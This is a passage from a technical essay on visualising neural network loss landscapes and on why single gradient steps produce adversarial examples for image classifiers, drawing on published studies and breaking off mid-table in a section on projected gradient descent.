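Widening the layers also made the landscapes look smoother. With eight times as many filters per layer, the 56-layer network's test error fell from 5.89% to 3.93% with skip connections and from 13.31% to 8.70% without them. Li and colleagues concluded that flatter-looking minima consistently have lower test error.

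Removing the skip connections from the 56-layer network raised its test error by 7.4 percentage points and its training error by 6.4 points, so most of the difference came from a failure to fit the training images. The jagged plot is therefore better evidence about why deep networks are hard to train than about why they generalise badly. When Li and colleagues used a smaller step size to retrain the version without skip connections, its training error dropped to 0.70% and its test error to 10.83%. That test error is still well above the 5.89% achieved with skip connections, so they do seem to help on new images too.

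The plots also don't account for some differences in test error. With skip connections, the innermost contour had almost the same width and shape at 20 layers as at 110, but the 110-layer network made about a fifth fewer test errors.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) further weakens the general claim that networks at flatter minima generalise better. It compared image classifiers trained with and without techniques such as weight decay and data augmentation, using sharpness measures that layer rescaling doesn't affect. The networks trained with these techniques often had sharper minima and still generalised better.

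The plots are fairly repeatable across random directions. Ten random directions gave nearly identical curves for VGG-9. For the 56-layer network without skip connections, the details changed from one pair of directions to the next, but the surface was jagged each time.

### Drawing the path of training

A plot along random directions shows almost none of the path that training took to a minimum, because almost all of that path is perpendicular to the plotted plane. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a size of about √(2/(πn)). For the small image network with 79,510 weights, this is about 0.003, so a movement of length 1 would appear on the plot as a movement of about 0.003.

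One early solution used the line from the initial to the final weights as one axis and a random direction as the other. The first axis captures the overall movement, but the random axis captures almost nothing, so any path looks straight.

Li and colleagues instead used principal component analysis to choose the two directions. They saved the weights after each pass over the data, subtracted the final weights from each saved copy, and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. The first principal component is the direction in which these rows vary most, and the second is the direction of most variation at right angles to the first. They used these two components as δ and η, plotted each saved copy as a dot on the plane, and drew the contours with the grid procedure.

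For VGG-9, between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths lay in these two dimensions. Early in training, the paths tended to cross the contours at right angles, as expected when moving straight downhill. Later, with small batches and weight decay, they ran almost parallel to the contours and circled the minimum, then turned inwards when the step size dropped. This resembles the walker in the river valley, who bounces between the hillsides until the steps get shorter.

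A network whose dot lies on the 0.5 contour didn't necessarily have a loss of 0.5, because the contours show the loss on the plane and the real weights were usually some distance off it. At the lower end of the reported range, the plot leaves out 60% of the variation. It is also disputable how much a high percentage of captured variation means, since some paths with no interesting structure produce one too.

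### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has hardly changed, and it is now used well beyond image classifiers. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two-direction formula for networks that learn by trial and error. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) applied a range of plotting methods to networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation. The landscapes looked smooth and convex near the solution, though the researchers had expected them to be complicated.

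Scaling still varies from paper to paper, which makes published plots hard to compare. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) normalises its random directions separately for each block of weights, rather than for each filter. The plots with 1,600 grid points use directions of length 1, so they still have the rescaling problem. They do, however, use the same vertical range for every layer.

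Principal components are still the standard axes for plotting training paths. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026) uses them for an electrical circuit whose adjustable resistances take the place of weights. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), the first two components account for over 90% of the variation when a small network learns to read digits. *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes and outperform leaky integrate-and-fire* (2026) uses the line from the initial to the final weights as its first axis and the main direction in which the path departs from that line as its second, so both ends of the path lie exactly on the plane.

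Another option is to plot along the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the loss curves most. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) provides a software package that does this in two to five dimensions. On one modern graphics card, finding three eigenvectors took 110 seconds, computing a two-dimensional landscape took 73 seconds, and computing a three-dimensional one took 927 seconds. Computing time grows quickly because each extra dimension multiplies the number of grid points. With 11 points per axis, two dimensions need 121 evaluations and five need 161,051.

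A five-dimensional surface can't be drawn, so the package draws a merge tree, which records the heights at which pools would appear and join if the landscape were flooded from below. Each basin starts its own pool, and two pools join when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. Chen and colleagues also combine the depths and sizes of the basins into one roughness score. For a 20-layer ResNet, the average score was about 40 times lower with skip connections than without. This agrees with the general finding of Li and colleagues, but the scores without skip connections varied so much between runs that their standard deviation exceeded their mean.

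Rescaling the layers changes the Hessian, so eigenvectors don't solve the rescaling problem by themselves. In the two-weight network, the loss curves most along (1, 1) at the first solution and along (0.1, 10) at the second.

For large language models, researchers sometimes plot test scores instead of the loss. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) moves the weights of six Qwen2.5 models along a direction and records each model's benchmark scores. In the larger models, the scores stay almost unchanged over some distance and then collapse, forming a basin that widens with model size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, has no clear basin. But a benchmark score changes only when the model's answers change, so the loss could be rising throughout the flat part of the plot.

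## What does a two-dimensional slice leave out?

A surface plot shows how the loss changes along two directions, but even a small network has tens of thousands. Any slice is representative if the surface curves about equally in all of them, but if a handful of directions hold nearly all the curvature, a random slice will almost certainly miss them.

### Averages over thousands of directions

Take a direction u of length 1. The curvature of the loss along u is uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. If H has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ and matching eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1, this equals

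uᵀHu = λ₁(u · v₁)² + … + λₙ(u · vₙ)²

The squared coordinates of the unit vector u along the eigenvectors are never negative and add up to 1, so the curvature along u is a weighted average of all n curvatures. If u is random, with every direction equally likely, each weight averages 1/n. The curvature along a random direction therefore equals, on average, the plain mean of all n curvatures.

Suppose a surface has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in every direction perpendicular to it. The curvature in a random direction averages 100/3,072, or about 0.03. Starting from a point with no slope, a move of length 0.5 in the curved direction raises the loss by 12.5, while a move of the same length in a random direction raises it by about 0.004 on average.

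Plotting more random directions hardly helps, because each has only about a three in 100 million chance of showing a curvature of even 1. A random plane is little better than a line, since its most curved direction has a curvature of only 0.065 on average. Filter normalisation gives some weights more influence, but the plot still shows average curvature.

On analogue chips, circuit noise disturbs all the weights at random. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that small noise with standard deviation σ raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures. A random slice is a sensible way to study the average effect of such noise, but a poor way to look for the most damaging disturbance.

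### Saddles that look like minima

The curvature in a slice is an average of the full surface's curvatures. At a bowl-shaped minimum these are all positive, so every slice shows a minimum. At a saddle point some are negative, so the average can have either sign. Li and colleagues concluded that if one of their plots bends downwards somewhere, the full surface does too, but a bowl-shaped plot shows only that upward curvature dominates on average.

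Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, measured how often random slices miss a saddle, using artificial surfaces whose curvatures they knew. The loss was

L(θ) = ½θ_(2n+1) · (θ_1² + … + θ_ñ² − θ_(ñ+1)² − … − θ_(2n)²)

At the point where the last parameter is 1 and all the others are 0, the surface has no slope. Its curvature is 1 in ñ directions, −1 in 2n − ñ directions and 0 in the last direction. With n = 900 and ñ = 1,000, the surface curves up in 1,000 directions and down in 800, so the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. But when Böttcher and Wheeler generated 10,000 random planes through it, only about 0.5% showed a saddle.

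They drew the entries of their directions from a standard normal distribution and did not rescale the directions to length 1, so the expected curvature is the sum of the principal curvatures rather than their mean. Here the sum is 200, and the curvature along a random direction has a standard deviation of 60. A random direction therefore curves downward only if its curvature is more than three standard deviations below the average.

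The result depends heavily on the balance between upward and downward directions, as Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, show with two further cases:

| Upward directions | Downward directions | Sum of curvatures | Random planes showing a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | practically none |

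Averaging many plots doesn't solve the problem, because upward and downward curves cancel. The averaged surface looks flat if the loss curves upward in 500 directions and downward in another 500, and it looks like a minimum if the split is 800 upward and 200 downward.

Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute Li and colleagues' statement that the curvatures in a plot are weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. They see the plot's curvatures as weighted averages of the Hessian's entries. The formula for uᵀHu supports Li and colleagues, because it applies to every direction in the plane, including the two in which the plot bends most and least. (If the directions don't have length 1, "weighted sum" would be more accurate.) This disagreement doesn't affect the finding about saddles.

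### Plotting along the Hessian's eigenvectors

Böttcher and Wheeler address this problem by plotting the loss along two Hessian eigenvectors, those with the largest positive and the most negative curvature, instead of along random directions.

Finding the Hessian's largest and most negative eigenvalues doesn't require writing out the matrix. Backpropagation gives the gradient g. Multiplying g by a fixed vector v gives a single number, g · v, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives the product Hv. A standard iterative method needs only such products to find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which was 5,007.9 for a 56-layer ResNet with 855,770 weights. Subtracting 5,007.9 from every eigenvalue makes the most negative one the largest in magnitude, so a second run of the method finds it, at −5,024.3. Adding 5,007.9 back gives its original value, −16.4.

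This ResNet seemed to sit at a minimum when plotted along random directions, even with filter normalisation, but the plot along the two eigenvectors showed a saddle. However, Böttcher and Wheeler report that the network already classified every training image correctly, with a loss of 0.00092. This type of loss can't go below zero, so moving downhill from the saddle could reduce it by at most 0.00092.

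The omission was larger for DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 7 million weights, whose extreme curvatures were −109.1 and 1,937.5. When Böttcher and Wheeler moved the weights about 0.2 along the direction of negative curvature, the training loss fell by a factor of more than ten. The plot along random directions had missed this drop, but the weights with the lowest plotted training loss had a large loss on test images. In a ten-layer network that learned a wavy curve from 50 points, a similar move lowered the training loss by over 26% and the test loss by about 6%.

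A plot along two eigenvectors shows the curvature in those two directions exactly and leaves out the rest. On the artificial surface, which curves up in 1,000 directions and down in 800, two upward eigenvectors give a bowl, two downward ones give a dome, and one of each gives a saddle, though all three plots are correct slices through the same point. A reader therefore needs to know which eigenvectors the plot uses, and even then can't tell from it how many other directions lead down.

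### Hidden curvature in trained networks

The artificial saddles have hundreds of downward directions, each as strongly curved as the upward ones. Slices of trained networks' loss landscapes may be much less misleading. Li and colleagues tested this by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian, λ_min and λ_max, at each point in their plots and mapping the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|, which would be 1 for the artificial saddles.

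In the regions that looked convex, the ratio was close to zero. For a DenseNet, it stayed below 1% over a large part of the plot. The jagged regions of other networks contained large negative curvatures. These results are good evidence that the smooth plots did not leave out major downward bends, because the eigenvalues cover every direction at each point, not only the two plotted.

Böttcher and Wheeler's measurements agree with this for the ResNet, where the ratio is 0.3%, but less well for DenseNet-121, where it is 5.6%. The two DenseNets may have been trained differently, and Li and colleagues' figure doesn't cover the whole plot.

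The ratio does not reveal hidden upward curvature. It shrinks as the largest eigenvalue grows, so a surface with one extremely steep direction easily passes the test. In the ResNet, the largest curvature of 5,007.9 adds only 0.006 to the average curvature along a random direction of length 1. A random slice can therefore correctly show that the surface is nearly convex while greatly understating how steep it gets. This is the more serious omission for robustness, because the steep upward directions do the damage.

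### Basins in language models

The same gap between typical and extreme directions appears in large language models. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found wide basins in the larger Qwen2.5 models along random directions, which it calls the "most-case" landscape. In the "worst-case" landscape, along the direction that does the most harm, the surface is so sharp that a small move is enough to ruin the model's performance.

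The two findings are compatible because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the worst one. With half a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00003, so someone could test random directions for years without finding the dangerous one. A wide basin is therefore evidence that a network tolerates accidental noise in its weights, but much weaker evidence that it tolerates changes chosen for their effect.

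### Principal components of a random walk

Plots along principal components avoid this averaging, because their axes follow the path of training. Their weakness is that they make even an aimless path look orderly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot shows for a pure random walk, where each step goes in a fresh random direction and there is no landscape at all. If the walk is long and the number of dimensions is much larger still, the k-th component captures a share of the variation equal to

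6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore captures 61% and the second 15%, for a total of 76%. (The paper's text gives roughly 60% for the first and 80% for both, which slightly overstates the second component's share.) Li and colleagues found 40% to 90% for VGG-9, a range that includes 76%, so a high percentage is weak evidence that the landscape confines training to a few dimensions. The small digit-reading network mentioned in the last section exceeded 90%, but a random walk with a steady drift can too, because its first component lines up with the drift.

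The shape of the path is just as misleading. After t of T steps, the walk's position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/T). If c = cos(πt/T), the first coordinate is proportional to c and the second to cos(2πt/T) = 2c² − 1, so the random walk traces a parabola. Drawn over contour lines, this smooth curve could easily be mistaken for a path that follows a bend in a valley. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the paths closely matched the predicted curves.

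They also considered a random walk inside a bowl. Each step first shrinks the distance to the minimum by a fraction α, then adds a random move of length 1. In a space of many dimensions, that move is almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, so by Pythagoras the squared distance r² becomes (1 − α)²r² + 1. It stops changing when

r = 1/√(α(2 − α))

With α = 0.02, the walker ends up circling the minimum at a distance of about five step lengths. Noise in a plain bowl could therefore explain the paths that Li and colleagues saw circling the minimum late in small-batch training.

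For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the principal components' shares of the variance resembled those of a random walk with drift. The plotted path alone is therefore poor evidence of how the landscape shaped training, even though the falling loss shows that training isn't aimless.

### What a straight line predicts

A plot of the loss along the line from the initial to the final weights is accurate only for that line, though people have used it to judge how hard a network was to train. Frankle's experiments had already shown that the smooth descent seen in small networks doesn't carry over to larger ones. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) likewise found that a steady fall in the loss is not a stable property of training. Where it does occur, it also occurs between the trained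 weights and unrelated random starting points, so the curve can't reveal much about the route that training took.

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (2021), Vlaar and Frankle varied one part of training at a time and compared how the loss changed along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained weights with the final test accuracy. Most of their experiments used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They counted any rise in the loss along the line as a barrier. Some barriers appeared only when they moved a single block of layers along the line and kept the others at their trained values.

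| Change to the training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | no barrier | better |
| Start from weights trained on random labels | higher barriers | worse, without weight decay |
| Use less training data | no barrier, or lower ones | worse |
| Remove batch normalisation | no barrier | worse |
| Add layers | higher barriers | better |

The first two rows fit the idea that barriers are a bad sign, and the other three contradict it. In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took networks with a barrier on the line, set the weights to the top of the barrier and trained again from there. The loss there was higher than at a random starting point, but the new networks trained faster, reached a higher test accuracy and had no barrier on the line from start to finish.

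These results are strong evidence that the shape of the line doesn't predict test accuracy. They are weaker evidence about the difficulty of training, which is separate from accuracy, since a smaller training set is easier to fit but gives a less accurate network. Changes to the starting weights that made the task easier tended to remove barriers, as long as they applied to the whole network. The shape of the line may therefore give some information about difficulty, but too little to draw a conclusion from a single plot.

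### Training and test surfaces

Every plot of the loss as a function of the weights also depends on the data used to compute the loss. Replacing the training images with test images changes the surface, even with the same weights and directions, and can change which of two minima looks flatter.

Jacobson and colleagues compared two methods of training 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One method added random noise to the weights during training. The other was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a distance ρ uphill at each step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. In filter-normalised plots of the training loss, a network trained with noise of strength 0.05 had a flatter minimum than any of three SAM networks. In plots of the test loss, the SAM networks with ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3 had flatter minima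 than the noise-trained one.

Jacobson and colleagues judged these plots by eye, and their own accuracy figures complicate the picture. They added random noise to the weights of networks trained with the same settings and measured the accuracy on test images:

| Training | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strength 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 70.43% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15% | 78.71% | 64.36% |
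| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 66.51% |

At the higher noise level, the noise-trained network lost 8 percentage points of accuracy, while the SAM networks lost 17 and 14. By that measure, it was also the flattest of the three on test data. Accuracy and loss can rank networks differently, so the plots may still be right, but these results make the reversal less certain.

Their measurements during training are better evidence that the two surfaces differ. At many points, they added random noise to the weights and recorded how much the loss rose on the training and test images. The rise was almost always larger on the test images. Late in training, it often grew on the test images while shrinking on the training images, so successive plots of the training loss would have shown the minimum getting flatter even as the test loss around it became steeper.

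## Why does one gradient step on the input find a fragile direction?

An attacker who tries random changes to an image will almost always miss the steepest direction, for the same reason random slices do. The gradient gives that direction without a search, and a single step based on it often changes the network's prediction.

### The best step for a given budget

For a short step δ, we can ignore curvature, and the loss changes by about

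g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

where g is the gradient over the n inputs. A max-norm budget of ε lets each input move by up to ε in either direction, however far the others move. We can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when input i moves the full distance ε in the direction in which the loss rises, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best step is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes.

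Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses only the sign of each slope, so an input coordinate with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a huge slope. This makes sense under the max norm, which limits each coordinate's change separately. Under a Euclidean limit, moving one coordinate further leaves less room to move the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

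In the two-input classifier from the first section, the gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.358, 0.119), so the sign step lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε. The score becomes

3(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 2 − 4ε

and the answer flips at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6 the input is (0.4, 1.6), the score is −0.4 and the loss has risen from 0.127 to 0.913. A step straight along the gradient reaches the decision boundary only after changing the first input by 0.6, so it needs a larger max-norm budget. It is the shorter route in Euclidean distance, though, at 0.63 against 0.71.

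Over this distance, the slopes alone again underestimate the rise in loss. The sign step is still the most damaging one within the budget, because the score is linear in the inputs and the loss rises whenever the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of the same type (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images changed by a sign step with ε = 0.25.

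Adversarial training defends a network by training it against the worst max-norm change to each input. To first order, this adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes, and such penalties tend to push many of the slopes to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to explain, for two-layer ReLU networks, why pictures of the input gradient look noisy after ordinary training and sparse after adversarial training.

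### Many small changes add up

A budget of 0.5 is not small for inputs of size 1. The two-input classifier has only two slopes to add up, whereas an image classifier has thousands.

An image with 8 bits per pixel can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. But a sign step of size ε changes a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 1/255 (one grey level), the score changes by 1.2. That would lower a two-class classifier's score from 2 to 0.8, and its probability for the right answer from 88% to 69%.

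Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If we raise or lower each input by ε according to a coin toss, the contributions to the score mostly cancel. The total change has mean zero and a standard deviation of ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.022, 55 times smaller than the change of 1.2 from the sign step.

The factor of 55 is √3,072. With n inputs, √n is the most that the sign step can gain over this kind of noise. The exact factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean norm, which equals √n only when all the weights have the same size. With 3,072 inputs, it is about 44 if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and 1 if only one input has a nonzero weight. In a deep network, the slopes at the input replace the weights, as long as those slopes stay roughly constant. A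 network can therefore classify grainy photographs reliably and still fail on a change that is no larger at any pixel than the grain.

### What one step did to image classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on three image classifiers. One was a softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The other two were maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.

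| Network | Data | Budget ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budgets are not all on the same scale. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, the budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images, whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, rather than to raw pixel values. The well-known demonstration of an invisible change used a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. With that budget, FGSM changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues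 presented this as an example and gave no error rate.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows how little random noise has in common with a gradient step. The paper trained maxout networks on MNIST images and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step on the input. Without noise in training, the error rate under attack was 89.4%. Training with noise of plus or minus 0.25 at every pixel lowered it only to 86.2%, and noise drawn evenly from between those values raised it slightly, to 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. Noise with an average of zero has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so noisy training images rarely contain anything like the damaging change.

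Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks are fragile because they behave very linearly and have many inputs. Networks built from ReLU or maxout neurons behave this way because it makes them easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that adversarial examples came from extreme nonlinearity, with tiny pockets of wrong answers scattered everywhere.

Several of their observations do suggest that adversarial examples don't lie in scattered pockets. When they varied ε for one digit, the maxout network's scores changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those made against only one member. If each network had its own scattered pockets, averaging over twelve should have helped much more. When a softmax classifier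 also failed on an example made against the maxout network, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The two models had learned similar directions, even though only the softmax classifier is linear.

### Slope and curvature roughly agree

Curvature, which we have ignored so far, usually helps the attacker, because the gradient tends to point towards the direction in which the surface curves upwards most. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the cosine of the angle between these two directions at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For an ordinary 18-layer ResNet, the cosine averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. After they trained the network further on adversarial examples, it averaged 0.90.

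A cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature is high for 3,072 dimensions. A step along the gradient is subject to a share of the largest curvature equal to the square of the cosine, or 0.18, which is nearly 600 times the average for a random direction.

Some of this agreement comes from how the loss depends on the network's output. In the two-input classifier, the slope and the curvature over the inputs both come entirely from the weight vector (3, −1), so the cosine is exactly 1. With ten classes there are ten scores, each with its own gradient, and the two directions can differ. The measurement also uses the gradient itself, while FGSM uses only its signs, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to FGSM.

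### Enlarged digits and tilted boundaries

The linear explanation met a serious objection within two years. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept that a sign step changes the score by an amount that grows with the number of inputs. But the score itself grows too. For a linear classifier without a bias, the answer flips when

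ε = |w · x| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

If we add inputs that resemble the existing ones, the top and bottom of this fraction grow by the same factor, so the required budget doesn't change.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. At each size they added a little noise to the images and trained a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, to separate 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took changes with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was therefore 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones.

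The experiment refutes the claim that more inputs always mean more fragility, but enlarging an image is a special way to add inputs, because the new pixels mostly repeat the old ones. The fraction above depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs of size 0.5 and all the weights have the same size. If every weight has the same sign as its input, flipping the answer takes ε = 0.5, however many inputs there are. If the signs are unrelated, the terms of w · x mostly cancel and leave a small score, so a typical image needs only ε = 0.009, and this value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as inputs are added.

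Tanay and Griffin also built a problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, the right half is either all black or all white, and the classifier has to identify which. The support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. A gradient step then turns the black half grey and eventually white, which changes both the classifier's answer and the correct answer.

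Petersen and Zech turn this into a condition for a linear classifier and a linear true rule. An adversarial example exists whenever the input lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. In the black-and-white problem the two boundaries coincide, so a step that crosses one also crosses the other.

Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier's boundary can lie too close to the data because images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation with almost no effect on accuracy. In their numerical example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance direction, it reduces the distance to the boundary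 from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path across the boundary then runs mostly in the low-variance direction, and it moves the point about 150 times further in that direction than the data typically vary. Test images are unlikely to lie that far out by chance, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

In their experiments, the boundary tilted most when they trained a linear classifier with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). It is less clear how much of a deep network's fragility comes from the same mechanism. The objection refutes the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce adversarial examples. It doesn't show that nonlinearity is the cause, since a tilted boundary can be flat.

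### How straight is the ground along the step?

We can measure whether real networks are linear over the length of an FGSM step. A ReLU network's input space is divided into many pieces, and the network is exactly linear within each one. At the edge of a piece, some neuron's input crosses zero and the slopes change. Petersen and Zech prove that a gradient step produces an adversarial example if it can go slightly past the decision boundary without leaving the current piece or changing the correct answer.

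In practice, an FGSM step usually leaves the linear piece it starts in. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) present an algorithm that finds every point where a line between two inputs crosses from one piece to another. It follows the line through the network one layer at a time and splits it wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. They applied it to lines from test images to their misclassified FGSM versions, and to random changes of the same size. The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, and in ordinary networks they typically crossed more per unit of length than the random lines did, with a median ratio of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more pieces per unit of length than the random one.

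Even if the line crosses many pieces, the slopes could be nearly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average difference was more than 250%, and they concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation was false.

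Their result is strong evidence that the gradient as a whole doesn't stay constant, but whether the step succeeds depends more directly on the slope along the step, which can stay the same when the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient at an image with two pixels is (1, 1), so that the sign step raises both pixels by ε, and that halfway along the step the gradient changes to (4, −2). The Euclidean length of this change is 300% of the original gradient's length. The slope along the step is 1 + 1 = 2 before the change and 4 − 2 = 2 after it, so the loss keeps rising at the same rate.

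Other measurements show more regularity. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the gradient to predict how a network's class scores would respond to a Euclidean version of FGSM, and the predictions were accurate for small steps. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces maps of the predicted classes around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, with the gradient direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. The decision boundaries on these maps are close to straight lines. But a random second axis is a poor way to look for bends, for the reasons given in the last section, and the scores can be nonlinear on either side of a straight boundary.

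*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that networks were almost linear at the scale of an attack, though less so in adversarial directions. Their average departure from linearity was about the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values. All the networks had been trained to be robust, so the result may not apply to ordinary ones.

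### A step can work on a network that isn't linear

Much of this dispute comes from treating two claims as one: that a gradient step changes the answer, and that the network is linear around the input. The change in a score f over a step δ is exactly

f(x + δ) − f(x) = the average of ∇f(x + tδ) · δ as t goes from 0 to 1

where ∇f is the gradient of the score over the inputs. For the step to succeed, this average has to be large enough to carry the score past zero. A network that is linear all around x meets the condition easily, provided the budget is big enough. But so does one that is linear only along the step, or one whose slope along the step varies wildly around a suitable average. FGSM's high success rates therefore tell us about an average slope along one line, and very little about the rest of the neighbourhood.

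Theorists have proved versions of both claims for untrained networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider an input with n coordinates and a Euclidean norm of √n. With high probability, the network's score and the norm of its gradient are both of order 1. If the activation function is smooth, the largest curvature is only about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore close to linear in every direction over a distance of about 1, so a gradient step of that length is enough to change the sign of the score. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, a step of length 1 is less than 2% of the input's norm.

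Their proof requires that the number of neurons not grow too fast with the number of inputs, which left open whether a very wide network might resist the step. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and extended the result to networks with more layers. They did this by proving that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, a weaker claim than in the earlier proof but enough to show that the step succeeds.

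Both results are for random, untrained networks, so neither shows what training adds. The exact line measurements suggest that it may add a good deal of nonlinearity. Montanari and Wu mention a proof of fragility for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers at most √n training examples, where n is the input dimension. That is about 55 examples for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

Bubeck and colleagues also showed that, for random ReLU networks, a fixed direction that depends only on the weights can replace the gradient. A step along it still changes the network's answer, provided the sign of the step suits the input's original score. An attacker could compute this direction once and reuse it, which may help explain why the same change can fool a network on many inputs.

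### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and measures the slopes again at each one, since they can change along the way. Each step moves every input value by a small amount α in the direction of the sign of the current gradient. If a value is then more than ε from its original, PGD moves it back to a distance of ε. Despite its name, PGD tries to increase the loss. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

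A score with a bend in it shows why this can matter. Let u and v be the changes to two inputs, with a budget of 1 each, and let the score be

s = 1 − u − ½v + 2uv

where a positive score is correct. At the start both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both inputs by 1. The score there is 1.5, higher than before, and the attack has made the network more certain of the right answer. PGD with steps of 0.4 does better:

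| Step | u | v | Score | Slope along u | Slope along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
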